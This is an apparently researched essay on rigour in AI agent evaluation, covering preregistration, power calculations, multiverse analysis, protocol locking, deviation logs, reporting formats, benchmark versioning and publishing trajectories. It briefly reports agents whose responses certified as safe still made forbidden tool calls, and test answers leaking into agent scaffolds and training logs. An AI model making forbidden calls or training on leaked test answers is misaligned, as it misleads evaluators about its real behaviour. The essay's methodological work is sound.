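A builder who publishes every weight and combining rule shows readers which choices produced a score, but not which other choices the builder tried and dropped. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions of a prompt on SWE-bench Verified. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of over 1.5 points between runs, so the best of the ten will, on average, score at least 2.3 points above the mean by luck. Even if the team describes the winning prompt accurately and releases all its code, readers will still mistake that luck for an improvement.

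This happens easily because many settings are defensible, reruns are easy, and papers usually report only one combination of settings. It can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers look for mistakes in the set-up after a disappointing result but often not after a good one.

Preregistration is a dated public commitment to a design and analysis, made before anyone sees the results. Medicine adopted it for clinical trials, and psychology took it up after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large replication project, 97 per cent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. Vaccaro (2026) gives these figures in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this difference if preregistration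 works, but it could also arise because more careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

### Degrees of freedom

Vaccaro examines behavioural experiments in which researchers treat language models as participants in economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks. The paper lists 31 "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results. They include the model version, the token budget, the memory settings, the wording of the prompt, the number of samples, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. Researchers can try another version of an experiment on a model in seconds for a few cents, whereas repeating it with human participants takes weeks and costs more.

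A simulation of anchoring shows how much these choices can matter. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick three models and a suitable prompt and truthfully report consistent human-like anchoring across model families.

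The simulation probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Part of the spread may come from real differences in how prone models are to anchoring and how much of it each question produces, rather than from arbitrary choices. Chance also pushes the extremes of 2,430 estimates further apart. Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration, and it illustrates well how much a selective report could hide.

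The proposed template asks researchers to commit to:

- exact model versions, sampling settings and limits on tokens, time and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule
- the version and prompt of any model judge
- rules for excluding malformed or refused responses
- every variant in a robustness check, all of which they must then report.

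Researchers also declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. The plan can have stages if they state the rule for moving between them, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy is above 90 per cent.

### What carries over to benchmarks

Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed to this problem because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to adjust. That is true of GSM8K. An interactive benchmark also fixes its tasks and usually its scorer, but whoever runs it may still choose the scaffold, the budget and how to treat crashes. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

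The parts of the template that matter depend on whether somebody is using a benchmark or building one:

| Part of the template | Testing an agent on an existing benchmark | Building a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and metric | Mostly fixed already; name the version and any subset | Fix before running the agents to be ranked |
| Model, prompts, tools, budget | Carries over in full | Fix for the builders' own agents, and set limits for others |
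| Simulated user and model judge | Often fixed already; record the versions | Carries over in full |
| Exclusions and retries | Carries over in full | Build the rule into the harness |
| Hypothesis and test | Needed for comparisons, such as a new scaffold against an old one | Often unnecessary |
| Pilot history | Versions of the agent tried on these tasks | Agents used to choose or repair tasks |

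Of the choices a study commits to in advance, the hypothesis is the least applicable to a leaderboard, because a leaderboard mostly describes agents rather than testing a prediction about them. Vaccaro's approach allows the leaderboard's builders to commit instead to an estimand and to the smallest gap between agents that they will count as a difference.

Builders need the pilot history to explain some of a benchmark's results. If they keep only the tasks that one model failed in the pilot, that model starts at a disadvantage, and readers can't tell why from the finished benchmark.

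Scoring trajectories adds further choices. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses language models to help analyse long runs. They warn that analysts can vary the judge model, the grading instructions, the unit of analysis (such as a tool call or a chain of actions) and the statistics. One of the tool's standard analyses therefore divides a run into phases using a closed list of labels, which the evaluator registers beforehand and can reuse for every run of the same kind. This prevents an analyst from adding a label such as "careful verification" after noticing that an agent they favour does a lot of it. Pilditch and colleagues accept that the labels may still be wrong.

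### How many tasks to run

The number of tasks belongs in the plan too, because a test that is too small mostly produces ties and lucky winners. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two agents, A and B, on the same tasks:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (p_A − p_B)²

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

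Here p_A and p_B are the true success rates, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' results on the same task. The constants z₁ and z₂ set the two error rates. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference).

Suppose an airline wants to tell an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If their results are independent, σ² is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and N is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.05², or about 1,090 tasks per agent. The agents need fewer if they share tasks and tend to succeed and fail on the same ones:

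| Correlation (ρ) | Tasks on which only one agent succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | about 1,090 |
| 0.3 | 25% | about 765 |
| 0.5 | 18% | about 547 |

Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise because a hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Before the main evaluation, evaluators can estimate the correlation between the agents' scores from a pilot or from published results for similar agents.

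Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. τ-bench's airline domain, for example, has 50 tasks. With one run per task and a correlation of 0.5, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would need to lead by about 18 points for a 50-task test to have 80 per cent power. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates power for the most favourable case, in which a change to an agent fixes some tasks and breaks none. Even then, 60 tasks give only a 7.9 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, and 80 per cent power requires 157 tasks.

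Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program inside a game engine, ran every model 16 times on each of 84 tasks. The smallest gap it could reliably detect was still 9.2 points for the median pair of models. Its tasks also share 11 game worlds, so they are not fully independent. Kotawala examined similar grouping by subject in MMLU-Pro, a question-and-answer benchmark. Before allowing for the grouping, the test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten; afterwards, it was too small to separate six.

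The formula covers one comparison. A leaderboard of ten agents has 45 pairs, and the simplest correction for that many comparisons (dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 45) more than doubles the number of tasks needed. Evaluators can also get the number wrong when they use an ordinary power calculator. Three of the five methods Kotawala examined give half the correct number if the user multiplies their output by (1 − ρ) to allow for shared tasks. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

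An evaluator who stops as soon as the favoured agent is ahead will too often conclude that it is better, so the evaluator must also choose the stopping rule before seeing results. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmark records to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusions as the full benchmark about which agent was ahead. The stopping rule was allowed to leave up to a quarter of comparisons unresolved, but it had to make few wrong calls and cover every group of tasks. It needed 15 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, 25 per cent in τ-bench and 90 per cent in SWE-bench Verified. These figures concern agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself be too small to support a claim about new tasks. They also depend on the required lead and the coverage rule, both of which Huang recommends setting beforehand.

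### Running the alternatives and reporting them all

Evaluators can run many specifications and publish every result, instead of choosing one specification in advance. Researchers call this multiverse analysis, and a chart of the results sorted by size is a specification curve. Multiverse analysis suits choices with no clear right answer, because readers can see whether the conclusion depends on those choices.

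*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested eight combinations of judge instructions on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares two models' answers. The answers to 500 prompts stayed fixed. GPT-4.1 mini's score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, where 50 means the two models are even. It scored just below 50 in the four set-ups that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and about 3 points above in the other four. An evaluator who ran only one set-up could therefore have named either model as the winner.

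Yorke also repeated every set-up unchanged. Rerunning the default moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Without the repeats, a reader would have attributed much of that change to the instructions. Three runs of the default placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28. Arena-Hard isn't interactive, and agents' runs would add their own variation. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternatives in advance and reporting each one's effect next to that of an unchanged repeat.

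For agents, the cost of trying alternative choices depends on whether they affect the run or only the scoring. For example, two simulated users, two memory limits and two scaffolds make eight kinds of run, which would cost about $4,000 for five runs of each of 50 tasks. Scoring each set of runs with three penalties for violations and two rules for combining attempts then gives 48 results at almost no extra cost. So builders can afford to try every reasonable scoring rule on stored trajectories, but have to be selective about run conditions.

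Automation is making large multiverse analyses easier to run in other fields. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to analyse the same survey data on immigration and welfare from different research perspectives, and the agents' logs supplied 4,392 specifications that had passed a methodological review. Agents that can run this many analyses could just as easily report only one of them.

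A multiverse analysis still requires commitment in advance, because somebody chooses which specifications go into it. A team could test six scaffolds and present only the three that agree as a robustness check. The proportion of specifications that favour an agent also isn't a probability, since adding ten near-copies of one prompt would change it. Vaccaro proposes preregistering the multiverse, along with a rule for summarising it. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), Zhu, Sun and colleagues likewise want evaluators to declare the conditions of a robustness test beforehand.

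### Locking the protocol

A written plan can stop matching what the software does. *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for evaluating speech models that builds the commitment into the harness. Before any scored run, the system records two "contracts". The execution contract covers the model version, software, hardware, numerical precision and settings. The scoring contract covers the dataset, the output format, how the system cleans up text, and the metric.

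A small trial run then tests the whole process from input to report. If it fails, the evaluation stops. AI agents help install the models and plan the run, but fixed programs with recorded versions do all the scoring. If anyone later changes a setting or a scoring rule, the system requires a new contract and gives the run a new identity, so the old score keeps its original meaning.

When Peng and colleagues re-evaluated three text-to-speech systems under a common contract, the error rates differed from the published ones by 0.02 to 0.52 percentage points, some higher and some lower. Several conditions changed at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The approach also hasn't been tried on agents. Most of the contract would transfer, but the execution side would have to add the scaffold, simulated user, budget and reset procedure.

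Locking prevents silent changes to a run, but a team can still lock a hundred runs and publish only the best. To prevent that, the team has to register the runs it intends to report or publish the list of all contracts.

Even with a public plan, a team can run the whole experiment in private and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address this by having researchers commit to testing a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers finish the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released. In the paper's data, the median wait for such a model was about ten days.

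They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models read pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was the right answer about half the time, and a configuration counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day at least 53 per cent of the time. Of 44 false effects, 32 (72.7 per cent) disappeared on the next model. In the other task, 17 of 23 (73.9 per cent) did.

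With only 100 pairs of diaries, a result of 53 per cent could easily arise by chance, and 24 per cent of the usable results in the published table are at least that high. Configurations that had produced a false effect did so again 27 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the others. Most of the false effects were therefore probably luck, and the protocol reduced the chance of a false finding from certainty to about one in four. A stricter threshold would reduce it further. The method suits claims about a scaffold or tool that ought to hold for the next model, such as "this memory system raises success rates". It can't help an airline choose between two agents already on sale.

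### Objections to committing in advance

Vaccaro argues that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it as such. This matters because they often find the most interesting behaviour by accident, and a rigid plan could discourage them from looking. With benchmarks, researchers can explore on one set of tasks and confirm on another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, developed its methods on one part of its data. Before scoring the test part, which it did only once, it fixed the size of each expected result and the wording it would use if a result failed. Nine of 13 outcomes came out as specified. The other four are also useful, and a paper without these commitments might have left them out.

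Committing to thresholds before running a pilot can lock in a mistake. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to find out whether a model could judge unfinished solutions to arithmetic problems. They first had to show that the judge was stable, and they set strict thresholds for this without a pilot. One threshold required a rank correlation of 0.90 between the judge's repeated rankings of the same candidate solutions, but the correlation was 0.40. In about 84 per cent of the tasks, the candidates were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The study ended after 52,988 requests without testing its scientific question. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2 per cent as many calls would have shown that both of the thresholds that ended the study could not be met.

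They now recommend running a pilot, simulating how the threshold would behave, and freezing it only if a sound instrument would pass at least 90 per cent of the time and a poor one at most 10 per cent. Benchmark builders can follow the same order. The pilot should use separate tasks where possible, and the plan should state what the builders learned from the pilot.

Evaluators can still usefully commit to a plan when model providers keep changing their systems, but naming a model version in the plan doesn't fix the model's behaviour. In the same study, Zhu and Zhang sent a judge 100 requests and repeated them, identical to the byte, the next day. Only 78 produced the same full ranking of ten candidates both times. Further tests showed that the delay wasn't the cause, since repeats agreed 80.5 per cent of the time on the same day and 80.0 per cent on different days. Four providers had similar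 problems, and the information they returned with each response didn't reveal them. Evaluators can plan for this variation by repeating runs, alternating between agents so that a change affects all of them, and recording the version that the provider reports with each reply.

This instability is also a reason to choose the metric in advance. With 22 rankings changed, agreement was 78 per cent on the full ranking, 95 per cent on the top candidate and 98.6 per cent on pairs of candidates. A team that chose its metric after seeing the results could have called the judge nearly stable.

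Finally, a published plan can help developers tune their agents to the test. Developers who know that unauthorised changes carry a heavy penalty can train their agents to avoid them, which is what the airline wants. But if they also know the exact customers and planted faults, they can train for those alone. So builders should usually publish the rules and keep the test tasks private.

If the rules are sensitive, builders can keep the plan private and publish its hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits that file. They release the plan after the runs, and readers check it against the hash. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) hashed its plan and every script, and its analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. Only a private repository records when the plan was frozen, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. Readers can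 check that the plan hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was hashed before the results came in. Depositing the hash with a public registry before the runs would solve this.

### Logging deviations

Few evaluations go exactly to plan. Chen, for instance, disclosed that two parts of the τ-bench study changed after pilot data came in. Such changes do little harm if readers can see them and judge whether the results influenced them.

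*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of what language models leave out of clinical advice, has a table that other benchmarks could copy. For each hypothesis, it lists the registered test, the analysis as run and any deviation. The table shows that only 245 of the 3,600 main-phase responses received the structured evaluation planned for all of them, that the analysis included pilot data the plan had excluded, and that a registered check on scoring quality never took place. Readers can therefore discount the affected results and trust the rows marked "identical".

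It would be useful to add what the team knew when it made each change. A log for an airline benchmark with 1,000 planned runs might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Plan | What happened | What the team had seen | How the report deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated user throughout | The provider withdrew the model after 300 runs | No scores | Reruns all 300 with the replacement, keeps the old runs |
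| Count every crash as a failure | A cluster fault killed 30 runs, and the team repeated them | Which runs crashed | Gives success as 71% with the repeats and 69% without |
| Score all 200 tasks | Six answer keys were wrong, and the team removed those tasks | Agent B's failures, which exposed the errors | Gives both scores and checks the keys for tasks that B passed |

The third entry is the most worrying. A team that looks for wrong answer keys only among one agent's failures will tend to raise that agent's score, even if every correction is right. The team should check a sample of passes and failures from all the agents, following a rule it wrote beforehand.

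The log should also include abandoned runs. Zhu and Zhang kept every batch they excluded from their analysis, along with the reason for excluding it. One exclusion covered a day on which two copies of their program wrote to the same folder, and they repeated that day's runs under a new label. If a team changes its headline metric after seeing scores, logging the change does not make the new metric equivalent to one chosen in advance. The team should report the planned metric first, label the new one exploratory, and test the new one on fresh runs.

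## Documenting an evaluation so that others can use it

A log of deviations helps only those readers who can tell which benchmark, which runs and which claim its entries refer to. That information belongs in three records, which people often treat as one:

| Record | One copy for each | What it contains | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark description | Release of the benchmark | Tasks, conditions of a run, scorer, intended claims, known faults | Someone choosing a benchmark or running an agent on it |
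| Run log | Run | Versions, trajectory, reason for stopping, verdict | Someone checking a score or studying how agents behave |
| Results report | Published claim | Scores, uncertainty, which runs counted, what the scores support | A buyer, regulator or researcher deciding what to conclude |

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an error that could be detected only from the run logs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower, which looks like the result of not being tailored to the benchmark.

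However, τ-bench computes a reward only when the conversation formally ends, for example when the simulated user sends a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and exited before that happened, so the scorer didn't run and the harness stored a 0. The scorer had graded 98 per cent of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51 per cent of the general one's. Liu graded the remaining runs from the stored tool calls, using the benchmark's rule. The general scaffold's success rate rose from 30 to 43 per cent, and the gap between the scaffolds closed.

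Most of the gain came from tasks where the right result is an unchanged database, which an agent can also get by doing nothing. But the rate also rose on tasks that require a change, from 28 to 33 per cent, and 23 of the ungraded runs contained the correct change. Reporting the share of graded runs next to the score would have alerted readers at once.

### What the formats ask for

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a 27-question form for describing a benchmark. The questions cover who made the evaluation and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. Builders name the judge and describe the protocol from preparing the inputs to the statistical analysis. If the judge is a model, they should also state which model it is, the prompting method, the temperature and any measured agreement with people or other judges. The worked examples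 cover image labelling, short programs and two-turn conversations, so none tests an agent with tools.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a card for each model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input tested, and has a row for each benchmark with the metric, score and prompting method. It also covers safety tests and risk assessments by third parties. The researchers argue that people choosing a model want its results across many benchmarks, which older forms don't give them, since a datasheet describes a dataset and a BenchmarkCard describes one benchmark.

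The card for Qwen3-4B-Base makes some gaps easy to see. Six of its 11 benchmarks have no stated metric, and it includes no safety tests or outside assessments. But the model's score on BFCL v3, a test of tool use, has a single row, as its mathematics scores do, and only a general footnote covers the scaffold and limits.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly named format that combines material from all three records. Software collects the material from existing databases, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. Each score also gets a five-level path, from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500. None of the levels records the benchmark's version, so results from two versions could share a path unless the version is part of the benchmark's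 name.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format for the run log. The log records the task, the environment, every action and result, timing, failures and the final status. A separate register lists each scoring rule, with its version where available, and a "drops manifest" lists the parts of the log not used in a score.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, set out a minimum standard for systems whose outputs change something outside them. It has six items:

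- the exact model, its sampling settings and its reasoning budget
- the harness, including prompts, memory, tools, retries and verifiers
- the environment's reset conditions, network access and credentials, and whether the run affected other people or live resources
- separate counts of outcomes attempted, technically completed, compliant with policy and externally verified
- repeated trials, costs, delays, human interventions and the severity of failures
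- archived trajectories and products, subject to privacy and security.

The formats differ most on the details that are specific to interactive tests:

| Format | Stopping | Reset | Counterparts | Scorer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eval Factsheets* | Only if builders put it in the protocol | Only if builders put it in the protocol | No specific item | Judge and its settings |
| *EvalCards* | No | No | No | Metric only |
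| *Evaluation Cards* | Partly, in a field for limits | Not among the settings it checks | Not among the settings it checks | Judge settings, for model judges |
| *Rollout Cards* | Final status of each run | Starting configuration, but no check that the reset worked | Messages and actions | Yes, where available |
| Zhu and Cai | Partly, through budgets and retries | Yes | Partly, as other people affected | Verifiers, but no version |

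The simulated user is the most neglected of these. An evaluator could complete most of the forms without naming the model that simulated the user.

Two other proposals concern the results report. Audit Cards record the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out and what access they had. Reuel and colleagues class them as a partial reporting framework with no format for run data, so all four details would need to come from a separate log. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, for instance that the testers got the model's best possible performance. It doesn't prescribe run settings either, but it calls for a reason to believe each step from the score to the claim, which the forms mostly lack. For an airline benchmark, one such assumption would be that simulated customers are as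 hard to serve as real ones.

### An audit of public reporting

Reuel and colleagues used their software to audit about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and looked for the settings needed to rerun each test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5 per cent of combinations. The output limit was missing in 95.6 per cent and the temperature in 93.9 per cent. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found neither in any combination.

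For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the model's developer and a third party had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

These figures cover only what the software collected, which may be less than evaluators wrote down. The data came from three evaluation frameworks, scraped leaderboards and community contributions, so the audit could easily have missed a step limit that a developer gave in the appendix of a technical report. A field that is always empty may also mean that none of the sources had a place for it.

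The audit's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark scored 10.7 per cent for completeness, equivalent to three of 28 fields. But many of the fields come from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card, whatever its own paper contains. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained exists only in Evaluation Cards, which explains why it was always empty.

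The audit is still good evidence that people who rely on public databases can't find out how an agent's run was limited. It also shows that they can rarely compare sources, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 51.9 per cent of 181 groups of results from several organisations, the results differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold. This figure may overstate the real disagreement, because the threshold makes no allowance for sampling error, which is large on small benchmarks.

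A short note can be enough to help readers interpret a difference between two published scores. Inspect Evals, a library of tests built on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports a score of 58.0 per cent for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent on the benchmark's leaderboard. According to the library's documentation, its figure comes from one attempt per task with no message limit, while the leaderboard used four attempts and a limit of 100 messages. The documentation also gives a standard error of 7.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

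### Official guidance

Governments have started to write guidance on evaluation, but little of it is settled for agents. In the United States, NIST released its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems, and following it is voluntary. The draft starts with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then covers running the evaluation, and ends with analysis and reporting. This order makes sense because evaluators decide what they want to learn before they choose a test. NIST plans separate guidelines for other types of evaluation, so a trial with real customers would need more than this document.

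A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts the system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The framework explicitly covers agents. The method suits an airline testing its own customer-service agent better than it suits the builder of a public leaderboard. The draft was open for comments from August 7 to October 6, 2026. Anyone who follows either text should cite it as a draft and give its date, since comments may lead to changes.

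NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026 that excludes agentic evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published a protocol that evaluators can use as an example for agents. It covers an evaluation from choosing tasks, through getting the best performance from the agent, to reaching an overall result. The protocol comes from one organisation and has no official standing.

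### Why the release number matters

τ²-bench shows how much can change under one name. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, describe the differences between release 0.2.0, from October 2025, and release 1.0.0, from March 2026. The older release scored the shop tasks as τ-bench did, by the final database and the required facts. In the newer one, 112 of the 114 shop tasks combine the database check with statements about the conversation that a model judge assesses. Only 40 of these tasks have any statements to assess. The other 72, along with two tasks that use the database check alone, therefore seem to depend only on the database. If one of them used to require the agent to mention a price difference, an agent that forgot to do so would have failed under the old release but could pass under the new one.

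Release 1.0.0 also changed the reference actions or the customer's brief in some shop and airline tasks but kept the same task numbers, so a researcher who matched results by number across releases would sometimes be comparing different tasks. Release 0.2.0 didn't fully fix the simulated user either, because it named the model only as "gpt-4.1", without a date. Wang and colleagues specify the dated version of the model and compare scores only within one release.

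Liu measured the effect of the new airline criteria by applying them to 800 stored runs, which kept the agents' behaviour the same. The verdict changed in 77 runs. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points depending on the model, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

Regrading of this kind takes few resources, but it only works if the old conversation still fits the task. When builders change what the customer wants, the agent has to run again. Terminal-Bench already makes this distinction in its version numbers. Software errors can also make regraded scores wrong. Liu regraded four files of telephone-support runs in which the agent had worked without a simulated user. The newer software did not detect this and rebuilt the phone without the user's tools, producing scores 59 to 82 points lower than before, although the scoring rules for these tasks hadn't changed.

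Liu recommends that a regrading program stop when too many replayed tool calls don't match the record, and that builders publish the scores from before and after regrading. Sierra published both sets of scores when it corrected τ²-bench's bank tasks, a change that moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Since release 2.0.0, the leaderboard has kept old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

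*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, has a stricter system. Each official release has a manifest that identifies the exact tasks, website code, benchmark code and operating-system images. To correct a mistake, the maintainers create a new manifest instead of changing the old one. Every run records which release it used, so official results stay separate from a developer's local experiments.

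It would be convenient to convert old scores instead of running agents again, but this doesn't work well for individual agents. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to their 19 agents' scores before and after the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

The line for converting old scores to new ones would turn 50 per cent into 54.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than the line predicts and rose three places, while the two weakest agents' scores fell. The likely reason is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents good enough to solve them. The changes in pass rates for the repaired tasks, which Terminal-Bench (2026) published with its release note, are more useful to readers than a conversion formula.

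Each new release splits the results into smaller groups, and providers may have withdrawn older models by the time somebody wants to rerun them. These drawbacks are a reason to release corrections in batches, but a poor reason to leave known errors in place. Builders can keep the old release available and run a few agents on both.

### Publishing trajectories

Liu found all these errors without running an agent, because HAL and Sierra had published their trajectories. Masters and colleagues give further examples of what can be learned from stored runs. In one published set of safety tests, 20.6 per cent of the responses certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls. On MLE-Bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, the pass rate for the same outputs was 34.2 per cent under one definition of a pass and 13.3 per cent under another.

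A review of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped failures without showing a count. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether the agent attempted every task.

The main danger in publishing trajectories is that they can reveal the test's answers. Many of HAL's public airline logs, for example, still contain the reference actions that τ-bench's scorer added, so a developer who trains a model on these logs trains it partly on the answers. HAL encrypts its archives, but its public decryption script contains the passphrase. The encryption probably keeps the logs out of text scraped automatically from the web, but anyone who wants to read them can use the script.

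Test material can also get into an agent in other ways. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page records that in December 2025 the team removed an agent's results because its scaffold contained examples from the test set.

Logs from trials with real customers contain names, bookings and perhaps payment details, and logs of security tests may contain working attacks. Masters and colleagues therefore allow redacted logs, restricted-access logs and metadata-only records, as long as the card states what is missing and why. But redaction makes some checks harder, as the lack of screenshots did in Dong and colleagues' audit.

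For a benchmark with private tasks, a reasonable compromise would be for the builders to publish basic facts about every run straight away, such as the release, the reason for stopping, whether the scorer ran, and any entries in the open-effects record. They could give outside auditors access to the full logs, and publish the logs once the tasks are retired.

Corrections to published logs also need to reach the people who use them. HAL's maintainers responded well to Liu's findings, confirming three of them within five weeks and adding warnings to the leaderboard. But as of November 3, 2026, the archives were unchanged, and somebody who had downloaded them in the summer would have no reason to check the website again. Liu suggests putting a file of known errors inside the dataset. Each logged action should also have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the scorer produced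 it.

### Completed forms and common standards

A completed form can still contain wrong answers. In their worked example for MT-Bench, Bordes and colleagues give its size as 80 questions but also describe it as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which fits a different benchmark, Chatbot Arena. Since even the form's designers made this mistake, busy benchmark builders are likely to make similar ones.

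A careful check of the form would still miss some errors. HAL's cost column counted certain model calls twice because its logging software recorded both a call and the wrapper around it. Liu found that the reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One agent's cost for 50 airline tasks was listed as $149.98 instead of $74.99, and either figure is believable. The error changed comparisons between agents because it affected only some of them. To catch this kind of mistake, a form would have to include the result of a check, such as the ratio between cost totals calculated in two ways, as well as the cost itself.

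The same case is an argument against standardising too early. HAL was built to give everyone a common way of measuring cost, so one counting error affected 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log. Liu also cites an October 2026 survey of agent evaluation, partly by the same research group, which warns that a widely used framework makes its default metrics very influential.

Forms can similarly narrow what people test. Most current forms grew out of question-and-answer testing, so they have an obvious place to record the model's temperature but not a customer who changes his mind halfway through. If buyers began to treat a complete form as a mark of quality, builders would have a reason to prefer tests that fit the fields. Reuel and colleagues try to avoid this by giving no grades or pass marks and by accepting partly filled records. This protects unusual tests but gives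 evaluators little reason to complete their records.

The lack of a common standard also causes problems. Masters and colleagues list 37 cases in which two pieces of software would calculate success, cost or time differently from the same evidence. Xuan and colleagues' preference for common reporting and varied environments seems right here. Evaluators would benefit from agreeing on what counts as a release, a crashed run or an ungraded run, because nobody learns anything from having several definitions of each. They would gain much less from measuring the same things in every customer-service benchmark, since one airline may care most about wrong refunds and another about whether passengers understood what they were told.

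People are more likely to follow any documentation standard if it takes little work. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. The harness can produce most of a run log, because it already has the stopping reason, the scorer's version and the simulated user's settings. The builders would then have to write only what software can't supply, chiefly the claim they want the scores to support and why they think the test supports it.

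## Two evaluation programmes written out

Xuan and colleagues list what builders should specify for the paper's coding and multi-agent scenarios but don't fill in the entries. In the two specifications below, a dagger (†) marks every invented setting.

### A coding agent that repairs faults

Suppose a company uses agent A to repair faults in its Python software and is thinking of switching to agent B.† It wants to test this claim: "Agent B resolves more reported faults than agent A when each has to check its own work, and it doesn't break more working code."†

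| Field | Setting | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated systems | Agents A and B as sold, with model, prompts, tools and memory frozen on 1 March† | Compares two products, not two models |
| Tasks | 200 faults from 20 Python projects, all reported after both models' training ended† | Covers reported faults in Python code |
| Admitted evidence | Issue text, starting files, commands and output, edits, test runs and final patch, but not the agent's own account of its work† | Covers what the agent did, not how well it explained it |
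| Test access | The agent can run the project's existing tests and write its own. It never sees the tests for the issue, and it submits once† | The agent had to decide for itself that the repair worked |
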